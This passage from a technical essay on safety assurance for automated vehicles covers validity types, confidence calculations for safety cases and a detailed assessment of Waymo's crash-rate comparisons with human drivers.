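Narrowing the claim works only if the shuttle stays within the narrower limits and the remaining claim is still the one the town needs. For example, a sound argument for attended daytime service does not justify removing the attendants.

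A safeguard can be worth more than further testing. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide a safety argument into two claims: that the system meets its requirements when its assumptions hold, and that it still does so when they fail. Suppose the road grips as well as the developer assumed in 99 per cent of pedestrian encounters. The shuttle stops in time in 99.9 per cent of those and in half of the rest. Its overall success rate is

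0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.994

so it fails in six encounters per 1,000. Perfect braking on good roads would only reduce this to five. A lower speed limit on slippery roads that raised the success rate there from 50 to 95 per cent would reduce it to 1.5.

### Why a strong result cannot make up for a failed check

Each kind of validity supports a different step between the evidence and the claim, and the argument needs all four steps. If a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in three steps and 50 per cent confident in the fourth, their confidence that all four hold cannot exceed 50 per cent, even though the average is 87 per cent. If a step fails, the evidence gives no good reason to think the shuttle is safe, but that doesn't mean the shuttle is dangerous.

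*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into a method that doesn't use probabilities. The method marks every claim as true, false or uncertain. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the supporting evidence is.

Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. They suppose there is strong evidence that the tool matches human experts on the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when inspecting a structure in person, and as long as that is unknown, the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain. This is a problem of construct validity, which testing on more photographs would not solve.

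Evidence accumulates when two items support the same step. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) treats this case separately and lets uncertainty fall as independent support increases. For the town's shuttles, the vehicles' logs and the crossing cameras could both support a claim about late detections, provided they do not share blind spots.

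A failed check can also be harmless if the error makes the system look worse than it is. If testers used only pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, the results would not represent ordinary service, but the detector would probably do better there. The safety case would still need evidence that the detector does better in service than in the tests.

### Where the four types compete

A developer can't maximise all four types of validity in one test. Track runs with and without the braking monitor clearly show the monitor's effect, but they leave out parked vans and pedestrians who change their minds. A road trial includes these, but so much else varies that it is harder to tell what prevented a collision.

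The usual solution is to run the track test first and then the road trial. The track test can establish that the monitor can prevent collisions, and the road trial can then show how often the conditions it needs occur on the road.

Counting late detections instead of injuries gives a more precise rate, but it weakens construct validity to improve conclusion validity, because late detections measure harm less directly. Reporting results for separate groups involves a similar trade-off, because each group's estimate is less precise. In the example where the detector found 460 of 500 children, the 95 per cent interval for its recall is about 89 to 94 per cent, several times wider than the interval for all pedestrians. The interval for children is still more useful to a town that wants to know whether children are safe.

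When improving one type of validity conflicts with improving another, the planned change again determines which to prioritize. If a town is about to remove the attendants, finding out what they did matters more than measuring the injury rate with them on board more precisely.

### Burton and Herd's calculation

Some researchers combine the doubts numerically. In an example by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, a machine-learning component has a target of 98 per cent and passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. Reviewers check 1,000 of the test labels and find 997 correct. The data supplier states that the data are 99.5 per cent representative of operation but gives no sample size or margin of error.

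The calculation uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An ordinary probability of 50 per cent could mean that half the tests failed or that nobody has run any. In subjective logic, the first case has high disbelief and the second has high uncertainty.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas. With r successes and s failures,

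belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight, which matters less as evidence accumulates. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. For the 40,000 tests, belief is 0.99495, disbelief is 0.00500 and uncertainty is 0.00005, so the estimate is still 99.5 per cent.

The next step, called trust discounting, allows for doubt about the labels. The label check gives a belief of 997/1,002, or 0.99501, that a label is correct. Multiplying the belief and disbelief from the tests by this number gives 0.98999 and 0.00497. The remaining 0.00504 becomes uncertainty. The estimate falls to

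0.98999 + 0.00504 / 2 = 99.25 per cent

The supplier's figure has no sample behind it, so someone has to decide how to divide it. A belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 correspond to an estimate of 99.5 per cent and reproduce Burton and Herd's result. Discounting again gives a belief of 0.98009, a disbelief of 0.00493 and an uncertainty of 0.01499, so the final estimate is

0.98009 + 0.01499 / 2 = 98.76 per cent

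Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution, which provides a 95 per cent interval:

| Evidence included | Validity type of the added doubt | Estimate | Lower end of interval | Tests that would give the same uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tests | Conclusion: is the sample large enough? | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
| Label check | Construct: does a "pass" mean a correct answer? | 99.25% | 98.2% | 395 |
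| Supplier's figure | External: do the data resemble operation? | 98.76% | 96.3% | 131 |

The final estimate is above the 98 per cent target, but the lower end of the interval is below it, so a developer who requires 95 per cent confidence cannot accept the claim yet. More tests would not help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and the supplier. Even with 398,000 passes in 400,000 tests, the lower end would still be about 96 per cent. The developer should gather evidence about how well the data represent operation.

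The calculation leaves out doubt about whether the component's errors lead to harm, which is also a matter of construct validity. Internal validity is not at issue because the claim is only about a success rate.

Herd and Burton applied the same method to a real network that recognises German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 per cent. The lower end of the interval was 95.6 per cent when they accounted only for sample size, and 94 per cent when they also included how well the network's stated confidence matched its accuracy. If the test data covered only 90 per cent of the combinations of conditions in the specification, the lower end would fall to 70 per cent. They assumed the coverage figures, rather than measuring them, to see how sensitive the result was to them.

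### Defeaters and recorded counter-arguments

In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first identify doubts about a safety case and only later, if at all, estimate how large they are. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that people have to judge the evidence and reasoning in a safety case, and that their judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine an argument if true, and try to refute each one. The goal is "indefeasible justification", meaning confidence that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the conclusion.

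In Burton and Herd's example, a reviewer using this approach would record two doubts, that the labels may be wrong and that the supplier has not explained the 99.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a separate argument that the means of judging test outcomes is sound, which would cover the labels. The label check partly answers the first doubt. Nothing answers the second, so the argument is incomplete, and the reviewer reaches the same decision without calculating the 98.76 per cent.

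The search for defeaters can also include doubts that are hard to quantify, such as whether a test measures safety, but it is less helpful for deciding which of 50 doubts to investigate first. An older method scores a claim by the share of its defeaters that reviewers have eliminated. Herd and Burton point out that eliminating three out of five defeaters does not justify 60 per cent confidence, because the remaining two might be trivial, or either could be enough to invalidate the claim. Herd, Kelly and colleagues have since combined the approaches by letting defeaters change the belief, disbelief and uncertainty in a subjective-logic argument.

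Waymo uses a less formal method, described in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023). The company writes its claims in ordinary language, arranges them in tables and records counter-arguments to them. It assesses the credibility of the argument from the top down and of the evidence from the bottom up, then checks how staff have carried out the process.

Written counter-arguments let later reviewers see which objections the company considered and why it rejected them. If circumstances change, reviewers can return to the objection that now matters. But staff can choose objections that are easy to answer. Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's method but do not publish the safety case, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding its counter-arguments are. Requiring at least one serious objection under each kind of validity would make it harder to leave out a whole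 class of doubt.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2017), made the strongest criticism of confidence calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined 12 proposals (Rushby, 2017) and altered the proponents' own examples to construct counterexamples in which the calculations gave implausible results. They also knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when safety engineers used it. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study.

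Suppose a safety case covers 20 hazards, with 99 per cent confidence in each of 19 and none in the last, which nobody has studied. Averaging the scores gives 94 per cent. If the developer adds 80 well-studied hazards, also with 99 per cent confidence in each, the average rises to 98 per cent, although the neglected hazard is as dangerous as before.

Multiplying the confidence in each claim has the opposite problem. Ten independent claims at 99 per cent each give about 90 per cent overall. If the author divides each claim into ten smaller ones and again assigns 99 per cent to each, the result falls to about 37 per cent, even though the evidence is the same.

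The result in Burton and Herd's example also depends on the method. Based on the label check, up to about 0.9 per cent of the labels could be wrong. If every wrong label hid a failure, the true pass rate would be 98.6 per cent. Suppose the supplier's figure means that the data cover 99.5 per cent of operating situations, and the component fails in all the others. The success rate in operation would then be 98.6 × 0.995, or 98.1 per cent, which is just above the target. If the supplier's figure were 99.3 per cent, the success rate would be 97.9 per cent, which is below the target. The decision therefore depends on whether the supplier's figure is right, which no formula can establish.

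Hafver and colleagues cite three later attempts to improve the calculations in response to the criticism, by Wang and colleagues in 2019, Nešić and colleagues in 2021, and Bloomfield and Rushby in 2022. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for Assurance 2.0, instead restricts the calculation to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. It adds up the doubts to show where an argument is weak, and does not use the total for overall decisions. This restriction would prevent the error with the neglected hazard, because an argument with an unstudied hazard would not pass the first review.

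Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend putting a probability into the claim itself where possible. "The shuttles have fewer than 0.26 injury collisions per million km" is a claim that driving data can test. "We are 98.76 per cent confident in our safety case" is much harder to test, because nobody has a large set of similar safety cases whose outcomes are known.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, concede that numerical methods depend on uncertain and subjective inputs, and argue for combining them with qualitative arguments. Numbers are most reliable for sampling error, and less so for whether the evidence is complete. When nobody understands a problem's structure well enough to list the possibilities, only qualitative judgement remains. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026)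 gives an example of a subjective input. Its cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The method then adds more uncertainty by hand to allow for limited knowledge of the data's quality.

Herd and Burton accept that more work is needed to test how well their distributions represent the real statistical uncertainty. Their traffic-sign study uses a real network, but it is still an illustration of the kind Graydon and Holloway criticised. Hafver and colleagues avoid false precision by leaving out the numbers, but they have not validated their method on real cases either.

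In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on their confidence in a small part of a safety case, an argument that an advanced AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. To reach 95 per cent confidence in this seven-part argument, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures, but found that trying to produce them improved the safety case. This suggests that the numbers are useful for comparing doubts and for showing that more tests would not help, but are a poor basis for approving a system that barely passes.

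### A review record for one shuttle claim

Three people should complete the record. The developer's test engineer writes the claim and lists the evidence. A reviewer who neither built the shuttle nor wrote its safety case adds the threats and the remaining doubts. The town official who is accountable for the service makes the decision and signs it.

Independence matters because even honest staff at a developer have reasons to stop looking for problems once the evidence seems favourable. Barrett and colleagues recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws. Insiders still have to take part, since outsiders may not know, for example, that a camera moved halfway through the trial. Hafver and colleagues likewise count knowledge as strong only if its source has no conflict of interest or a trusted party without one has verified it, so the data supplier's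 unexplained figure does not count as strong.

The official also needs to understand what the signature means. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers record what they do not understand and whether those gaps matter. They worked through the proposal in two scenarios but have not tested whether it measures understanding reliably.

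The record below is for this claim: "On the town loop, all year from 6 a.m. to midnight and without an attendant, version 3.1 recognises a pedestrian too late to stop in fewer than one encounter in 10,000."

| Type | Threat | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Decision | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Recall does not measure whether recognition comes in time | The detector found 9,940 of 10,000 pedestrians in test images | The 60 misses may include people directly ahead | Gather evidence: compare recognition distance with stopping distance | Crossing cameras show a late recognition that the shuttle's log missed |
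| Conclusion | Too few checked encounters | Version 3.1 met about 30,000 pedestrians in autumn, but nobody has checked when it recognised them | The rate of late recognition is unknown | Gather evidence: check all 30,000 against camera footage | Many of the encounters prove to involve the same group of people |
| Internal | Pedestrians waited for the attendant's signal, which gave the detector more time | Records of the stop button | Nods and gestures left no record | Add a safeguard: keep attendants on board, and later have them follow by car with a remote stop | Late recognitions increase after attendants leave the shuttle |
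| External | Darkness and winter differ from the trial | Driving from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., mid-September to November | Performance at night and in winter is unknown | Narrow the claim to the hours and months of the trial | The software, sensors, route or hours change |

Overall, the town refuses the claim as written and continues the attended daytime service while the developer gathers the missing evidence. If the developer finds no late recognition among the 30,000 encounters, and the encounters are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of late recognition will be almost exactly one in 10,000. That would support the claim for attended driving in autumn daylight. A single late recognition would raise the bound to about one in 6,300, and the claim would fail even under those conditions.

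## A worked assessment: Waymo's crash record

Waymo states that its robotaxis are "already making roads safer" where they operate. To support this, it compares the crash rate per mile of its driverless vehicles with that of human drivers. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, states that as of December 2025 only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous comparison.

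### Three comparisons with human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, in 2025. It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles, meaning that no human driver was in the vehicle, though on many trips there was no passenger either. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to the US regulator NHTSA, and built the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas. They then compared the rates for each type of crash, such as collisions at intersections or with pedestrians.

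Waymo uses the same methods on a public data page, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

The third comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

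The human benchmarks differ in several ways:

| | Waymo's researchers | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that count | Injuries, airbag deployments, serious injuries | Any crash that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human crashes that nobody reported | Added for injury crashes, assuming that police never hear of 32% | Not added; the IIHS instead removed minor Waymo crashes |
| Area | Counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most | Whole urban areas |
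| Roads | No freeways | No freeways |
| Vehicles | Passenger vehicles | All vehicles |

### The RAVE checklist

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks comparisons of this kind above raw crash counts, but notes that dividing by miles does not make a comparison valid. The most detailed guidance on what else it needs is the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, wrote with researchers from universities, insurers and other companies. Its 15 recommendations come under three headings: quality and validity, transparency, and interpretation. The main ones also correspond to the four types of validity:

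| RAVE recommendation | Validity type it mainly serves | Example from the Waymo comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crash and mileage data compatible | Construct and internal | Both sides exclude freeways |
| Favour outcomes that are directly measurable | Construct | Nobody has to judge whether an airbag deployed |
| Be cautious in relating minor crashes to severe ones | Construct | Few injuries do not prove few deaths |
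| Quantify uncertainty | Conclusion | Waymo and the IIHS report 95% intervals |
| Underestimate safety where bias remains | Internal | The IIHS counts borderline cases as crashes |
| Describe the make-up of both sets of data | Internal | The IIHS compares speed limits, lighting and road surfaces |
| Describe the deployment | External | Waymo gives its mileage by city |
| Keep conclusions within the study design | External | The IIHS limits its results to the vehicles it studied |

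Waymo says its research complies with the checklist. Two of the three IIHS researchers helped write the checklist, and the IIHS used Waymo's own mileage figures, so its results are not fully independent of Waymo's. However, if Waymo's cars actually crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to produce the IIHS result.

### Construct validity: what counts as a crash

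Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused even slight damage. Teoh and colleagues mention a vehicle that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They removed duplicates from 1,692 reports by all companies, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or involved manual driving, along with two that had incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

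The result depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's driverless vehicles accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents. Teoh and colleagues classed 25 as reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as not reportable:

| Waymo incidents counted | Crashes per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable and possibly reportable (64) | 1.28 | 68% lower |
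| Reportable only (25) | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares scrapes with crashes police recorded. Teoh and colleagues took their headline figure from the less favourable of the other two rows. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in all companies' reports and found them in 68 per cent of the incidents they classed as reportable, 42 per cent of the possible ones and 16 per cent of the rest. Their judgements therefore agree reasonably well with what happened, although some crashes they excluded did reach the police.

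Differences in police reporting also affect the comparison between cities. The IIHS found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction, all crashes (95% interval) | Reduction, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% (66 to 84%) | 82% |
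| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% (37 to 89%) | 78% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% (4 to 58%) | 76% |

The intervals here treat the human rates as exact. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Waymo's reductions in Phoenix and San Francisco, but Waymo's crash rates in the two cities differ much less than the human rates do. If human drivers in San Francisco crashed at the same rate as those in Phoenix, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 66 per cent instead of 35.

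Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The IIHS data fit this explanation. Of the human-driver crashes that police recorded, 53 per cent involved an injury in the San Francisco area, compared with 44 per cent in Los Angeles and 29 per cent in Phoenix. This pattern would occur if police around San Francisco recorded fewer minor crashes. Arizona also requires a police report at $300 of damage, while California requires one at $1,000. For injury crashes, which police record more consistently, the reductions in the three cities are nearly the same. They are based on only seven, two and five Waymo crashes respectively, so real differences could still exist.

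A different mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo compares its record with the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers. Using the crash rate instead would make the robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

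Even a well-matched crash rate does not measure every part of safety. Illegally passing a stopped school bus counts only if someone is hit. Waymo also excludes crashes that its vehicles may have helped cause without making contact, because police records for human drivers omit such vehicles too. A crash with one minor injury counts the same no matter who is hurt, even a child such as the nine-year-old whom a Waymo vehicle struck in a school zone. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating that crash.

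A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles the robotaxis add to the roads. The IIHS notes that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This threshold is wrong because the effect depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. At Waymo's reported injury-crash rates, a robotaxi could drive 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, every robotaxi mile could add to the number of injury crashes.

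Some critics, including Streetsblog, object that human drivers set too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", but they consider both the average driver and a more careful driver legitimate comparisons. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It adds that it uses its safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough.

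This reply adequately defends the claim that Waymo has fewer crashes than average. It doesn't answer the critics' question, but careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than about a fifth of the average to match Waymo's.

### Conclusion validity: which figures are precise

Whether Waymo has driven enough miles for a comparison with human drivers depends on how many crashes it has had and how large the difference in crash rates is. Some people doubt that its mileage is enough, because people drive billions of miles in the same cities, but Waymo correctly answers that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller of the two records. In its example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval for the reduction hardly changes once the human record exceeds 100 million miles.

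In the table below, the first three Waymo counts follow from its published percentages and differences, and the intervals again treat the human rate as exact:

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79 to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77 to 85% fewer |
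| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85 to 99% fewer |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84 to 97% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer | 36 to 58% fewer |
| Airbag deployment, head-on | 9 | 13 | 31% fewer | 68% fewer to 31% more |

The intervals are narrow for injuries and airbags, but the head-on figure is compatible with no improvement. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, but it is clear because the expected number is much higher. A smaller record would have given a less precise answer. At the current benchmark, human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury crashes in 56.7 million miles, the distance in the peer-reviewed study. If a fleet had two over that distance, the estimated reduction would be 83 per cent, with an interval from 39 to 98 per cent.

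The IIHS results are less precise for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes, with an interval from 63 to 98 per cent. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40 per cent less often, with an interval from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. Waymo's estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62 per cent lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger record, with nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65, makes a higher rate unlikely.

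The main gap is deaths, which Waymo does not report separately because it says it has not driven far enough to establish a difference in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about six such vehicles in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any it has yet to classify because it is waiting for a police report.

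If none of the three crashes was fatal, there is about a 0.25 per cent chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had so few fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, the chance is 15 per cent, so we can't rule out that Waymo's fleet is as deadly as human drivers. An analyst could check how many were fatal in the federal crash reports, which Waymo lists by number. Even a low count would need careful interpretation, because a fleet's fatal crashes may happen in quite different ways from its minor ones.

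Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it would miss any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause.

The intervals do not account for uncertainty in the benchmark. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This is a national estimate from several sources, and the company acknowledges that the true share may vary between places. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. That difference is larger than the whole margin of error from counting 183 crashes.

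### Internal validity: driver, route or remote staff

Location makes the largest difference of the things that a human benchmark has to match. In San Francisco, Waymo first tested its driverless vehicles in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in the dense parts of the city, where the expected human crash rate was over 30 per cent above the average. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo describe a study by Chen and colleagues that found this change. A fixed county benchmark would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by how much Waymo drives there.

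The choice of area also helps to explain why Waymo and the IIHS differ so much over San Francisco:

| City | IIHS human injury-crash rate per million miles | The same, with unreported crashes added | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.3 | 1.9 | 6.71 |

Once unreported crashes are added, the two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS's. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's driverless service at the time operated roughly within San Francisco. Crowded city streets have more crashes per mile than the surrounding region, so Waymo's benchmark is probably the closer match. However, it depends more on a model.

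Waymo's conclusion still holds under the less favourable benchmark. Its current injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, 90 per cent below its own benchmark and 48 per cent below the unadjusted IIHS rate. Across the four cities in the IIHS study, Waymo has had about 176 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 378 at the unadjusted IIHS rates, so Waymo's total is 53 per cent lower. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts every injury alleged against Waymo's vehicles, but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers.

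Neither benchmark accounts for the time of day. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night, the comparison understates its advantage. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones, though police had not recorded the limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Slower roads may make injuries less likely. Without mileage broken down by lighting and speed limit, nobody can calculate how much these differences affect the comparison.

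Waymo's vehicles are also newer than the average car, so features such as automatic emergency braking could explain part of the result. Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re checked this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92 per cent fewer than cars of all ages. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference, at least in insurance claims.

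Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles that crashed were empty. Six of those crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied vehicles. If the rate had been the same for empty vehicles as for occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction in them would have been 66 per cent instead of 75. Waymo accepts that empty vehicles may explain part of the benefit, but points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply because the objection does not apply to airbag deployments.

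Critics also ask whether the vehicles are really autonomous if remote staff sometimes help them. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the design, and that an outside auditor found its programme follows industry best practice. As with the town shuttle's attendants, the record supports a claim about the software and the staff together, but not about the software alone or about a service with fewer remote staff per vehicle.

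### External validity: new cities, freeways, winter and software

Waymo's page reports reductions in injury crashes ranging from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, with Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta in between. Success in five cities with different street layouts is better evidence for a sixth than success in one would be. Early results in a new city are weak evidence. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was about 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

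Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, or to other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the vehicles safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and says that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo argues that good results in service also increase confidence in its process for approving new areas. That is reasonable if the process checks for hazards that differ from place to place, but outsiders cannot tell from Phoenix crash rates whether Waymo made those checks, so they would need to see them.

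The evidence does not cover freeways. Waymo has driven some freeway miles but says they are too few for a comparison, and the IIHS excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless vehicles did not use them during its study. Over a fifth of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data were on freeways. Speeds are higher there, so a vehicle has to detect hazards from further away, and stopping in a lane may be more dangerous than on a city street.

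The comparison also excludes snowy winters. Waymo acknowledges that none of its cities has much snow, so neither its own data nor the benchmark covers those conditions. Matching the benchmark more closely to Phoenix or Los Angeles improves internal validity for those cities but adds no information about icy roads in a northern city.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by noting that researchers studying safety features such as emergency braking routinely combine versions, and even manufacturers. It adds that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make each estimate less precise. Most of the miles are fairly recent. In four of the five cities, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and another 92 million by the end of June.

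Pooling can still hide a bad release. If a new version had doubled the injury-crash rate during the last 10 million miles, Waymo would have had about seven extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82.1 to 81.5 per cent. Waymo says it evaluates each release separately in its safety case. The pooled crash record is evidence that this process has worked well on average, but anyone assessing whether the latest release is safe has to examine its tests.

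### The strongest claim that the record supports

All four checks support a claim such as this:

Waymo's driverless service, including its remote staff, had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, probably less than half as many. This comparison covers driving through June 2026 on surface streets in the parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta where Waymo operated.

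"More than half" is lower than Waymo's 82 per cent because it allows for the least favourable human benchmark. The claim covers only injury crashes that have already happened, not overall safety or future performance.

The record does not support the stronger claim that "Waymo's vehicles kill fewer people per mile than human drivers." The result for serious injuries makes this plausible, but Waymo has not published a separate comparison of fatal crashes. A developer making the claim would have to state the number of fatal crashes and compare the rate per mile with that of human drivers on the same streets.

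Waymo's crash record also doesn't support the claim that its vehicles will be safer than human drivers wherever the company operates next. Supporting that claim would require results from freeways and snow, an assessment of the hazards in each new city, and tests of the software version the vehicles will run there.

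## Which kinds of validity assurance practice under-examines

Public arguments about autonomous vehicles are often about how far the vehicles have driven (conclusion validity) and whether a safety record from one city will hold in another (external validity). Developers and reviewers may therefore examine construct and internal validity less closely. Standards, faults found in real safety cases and surveys of testers only partly support this hypothesis.

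### What the main guidance covers

The main standards and guidance cover the four types of validity under other names, so comparing them means looking for the concepts rather than the terms.

UL, the American safety organisation that publishes UL 4600, describes the standard as criteria for judging a safety case rather than a development process. Developers must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to find hazards. The first edition set no pass/fail criteria and no benchmarks for road testing, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. Loba and colleagues write that UL 4600 has no requirements for how to construct the argument.

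ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard that includes the zero-event formula. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers design, verification and validation. ISO listed it for revision seven months after publishing it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components whose inadequate output could make a vehicle behave unsafely. The University of York's SACE guidance is free to read. The latest revision by Hawkins and colleagues mainly changed its verification stage.

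UL and ISO sell their standards, so the table relies on public information about them. An empty cell for one of these standards does not mean that its full text omits the subject.

| Guidance | Construct validity | Conclusion validity | Internal validity | External validity | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
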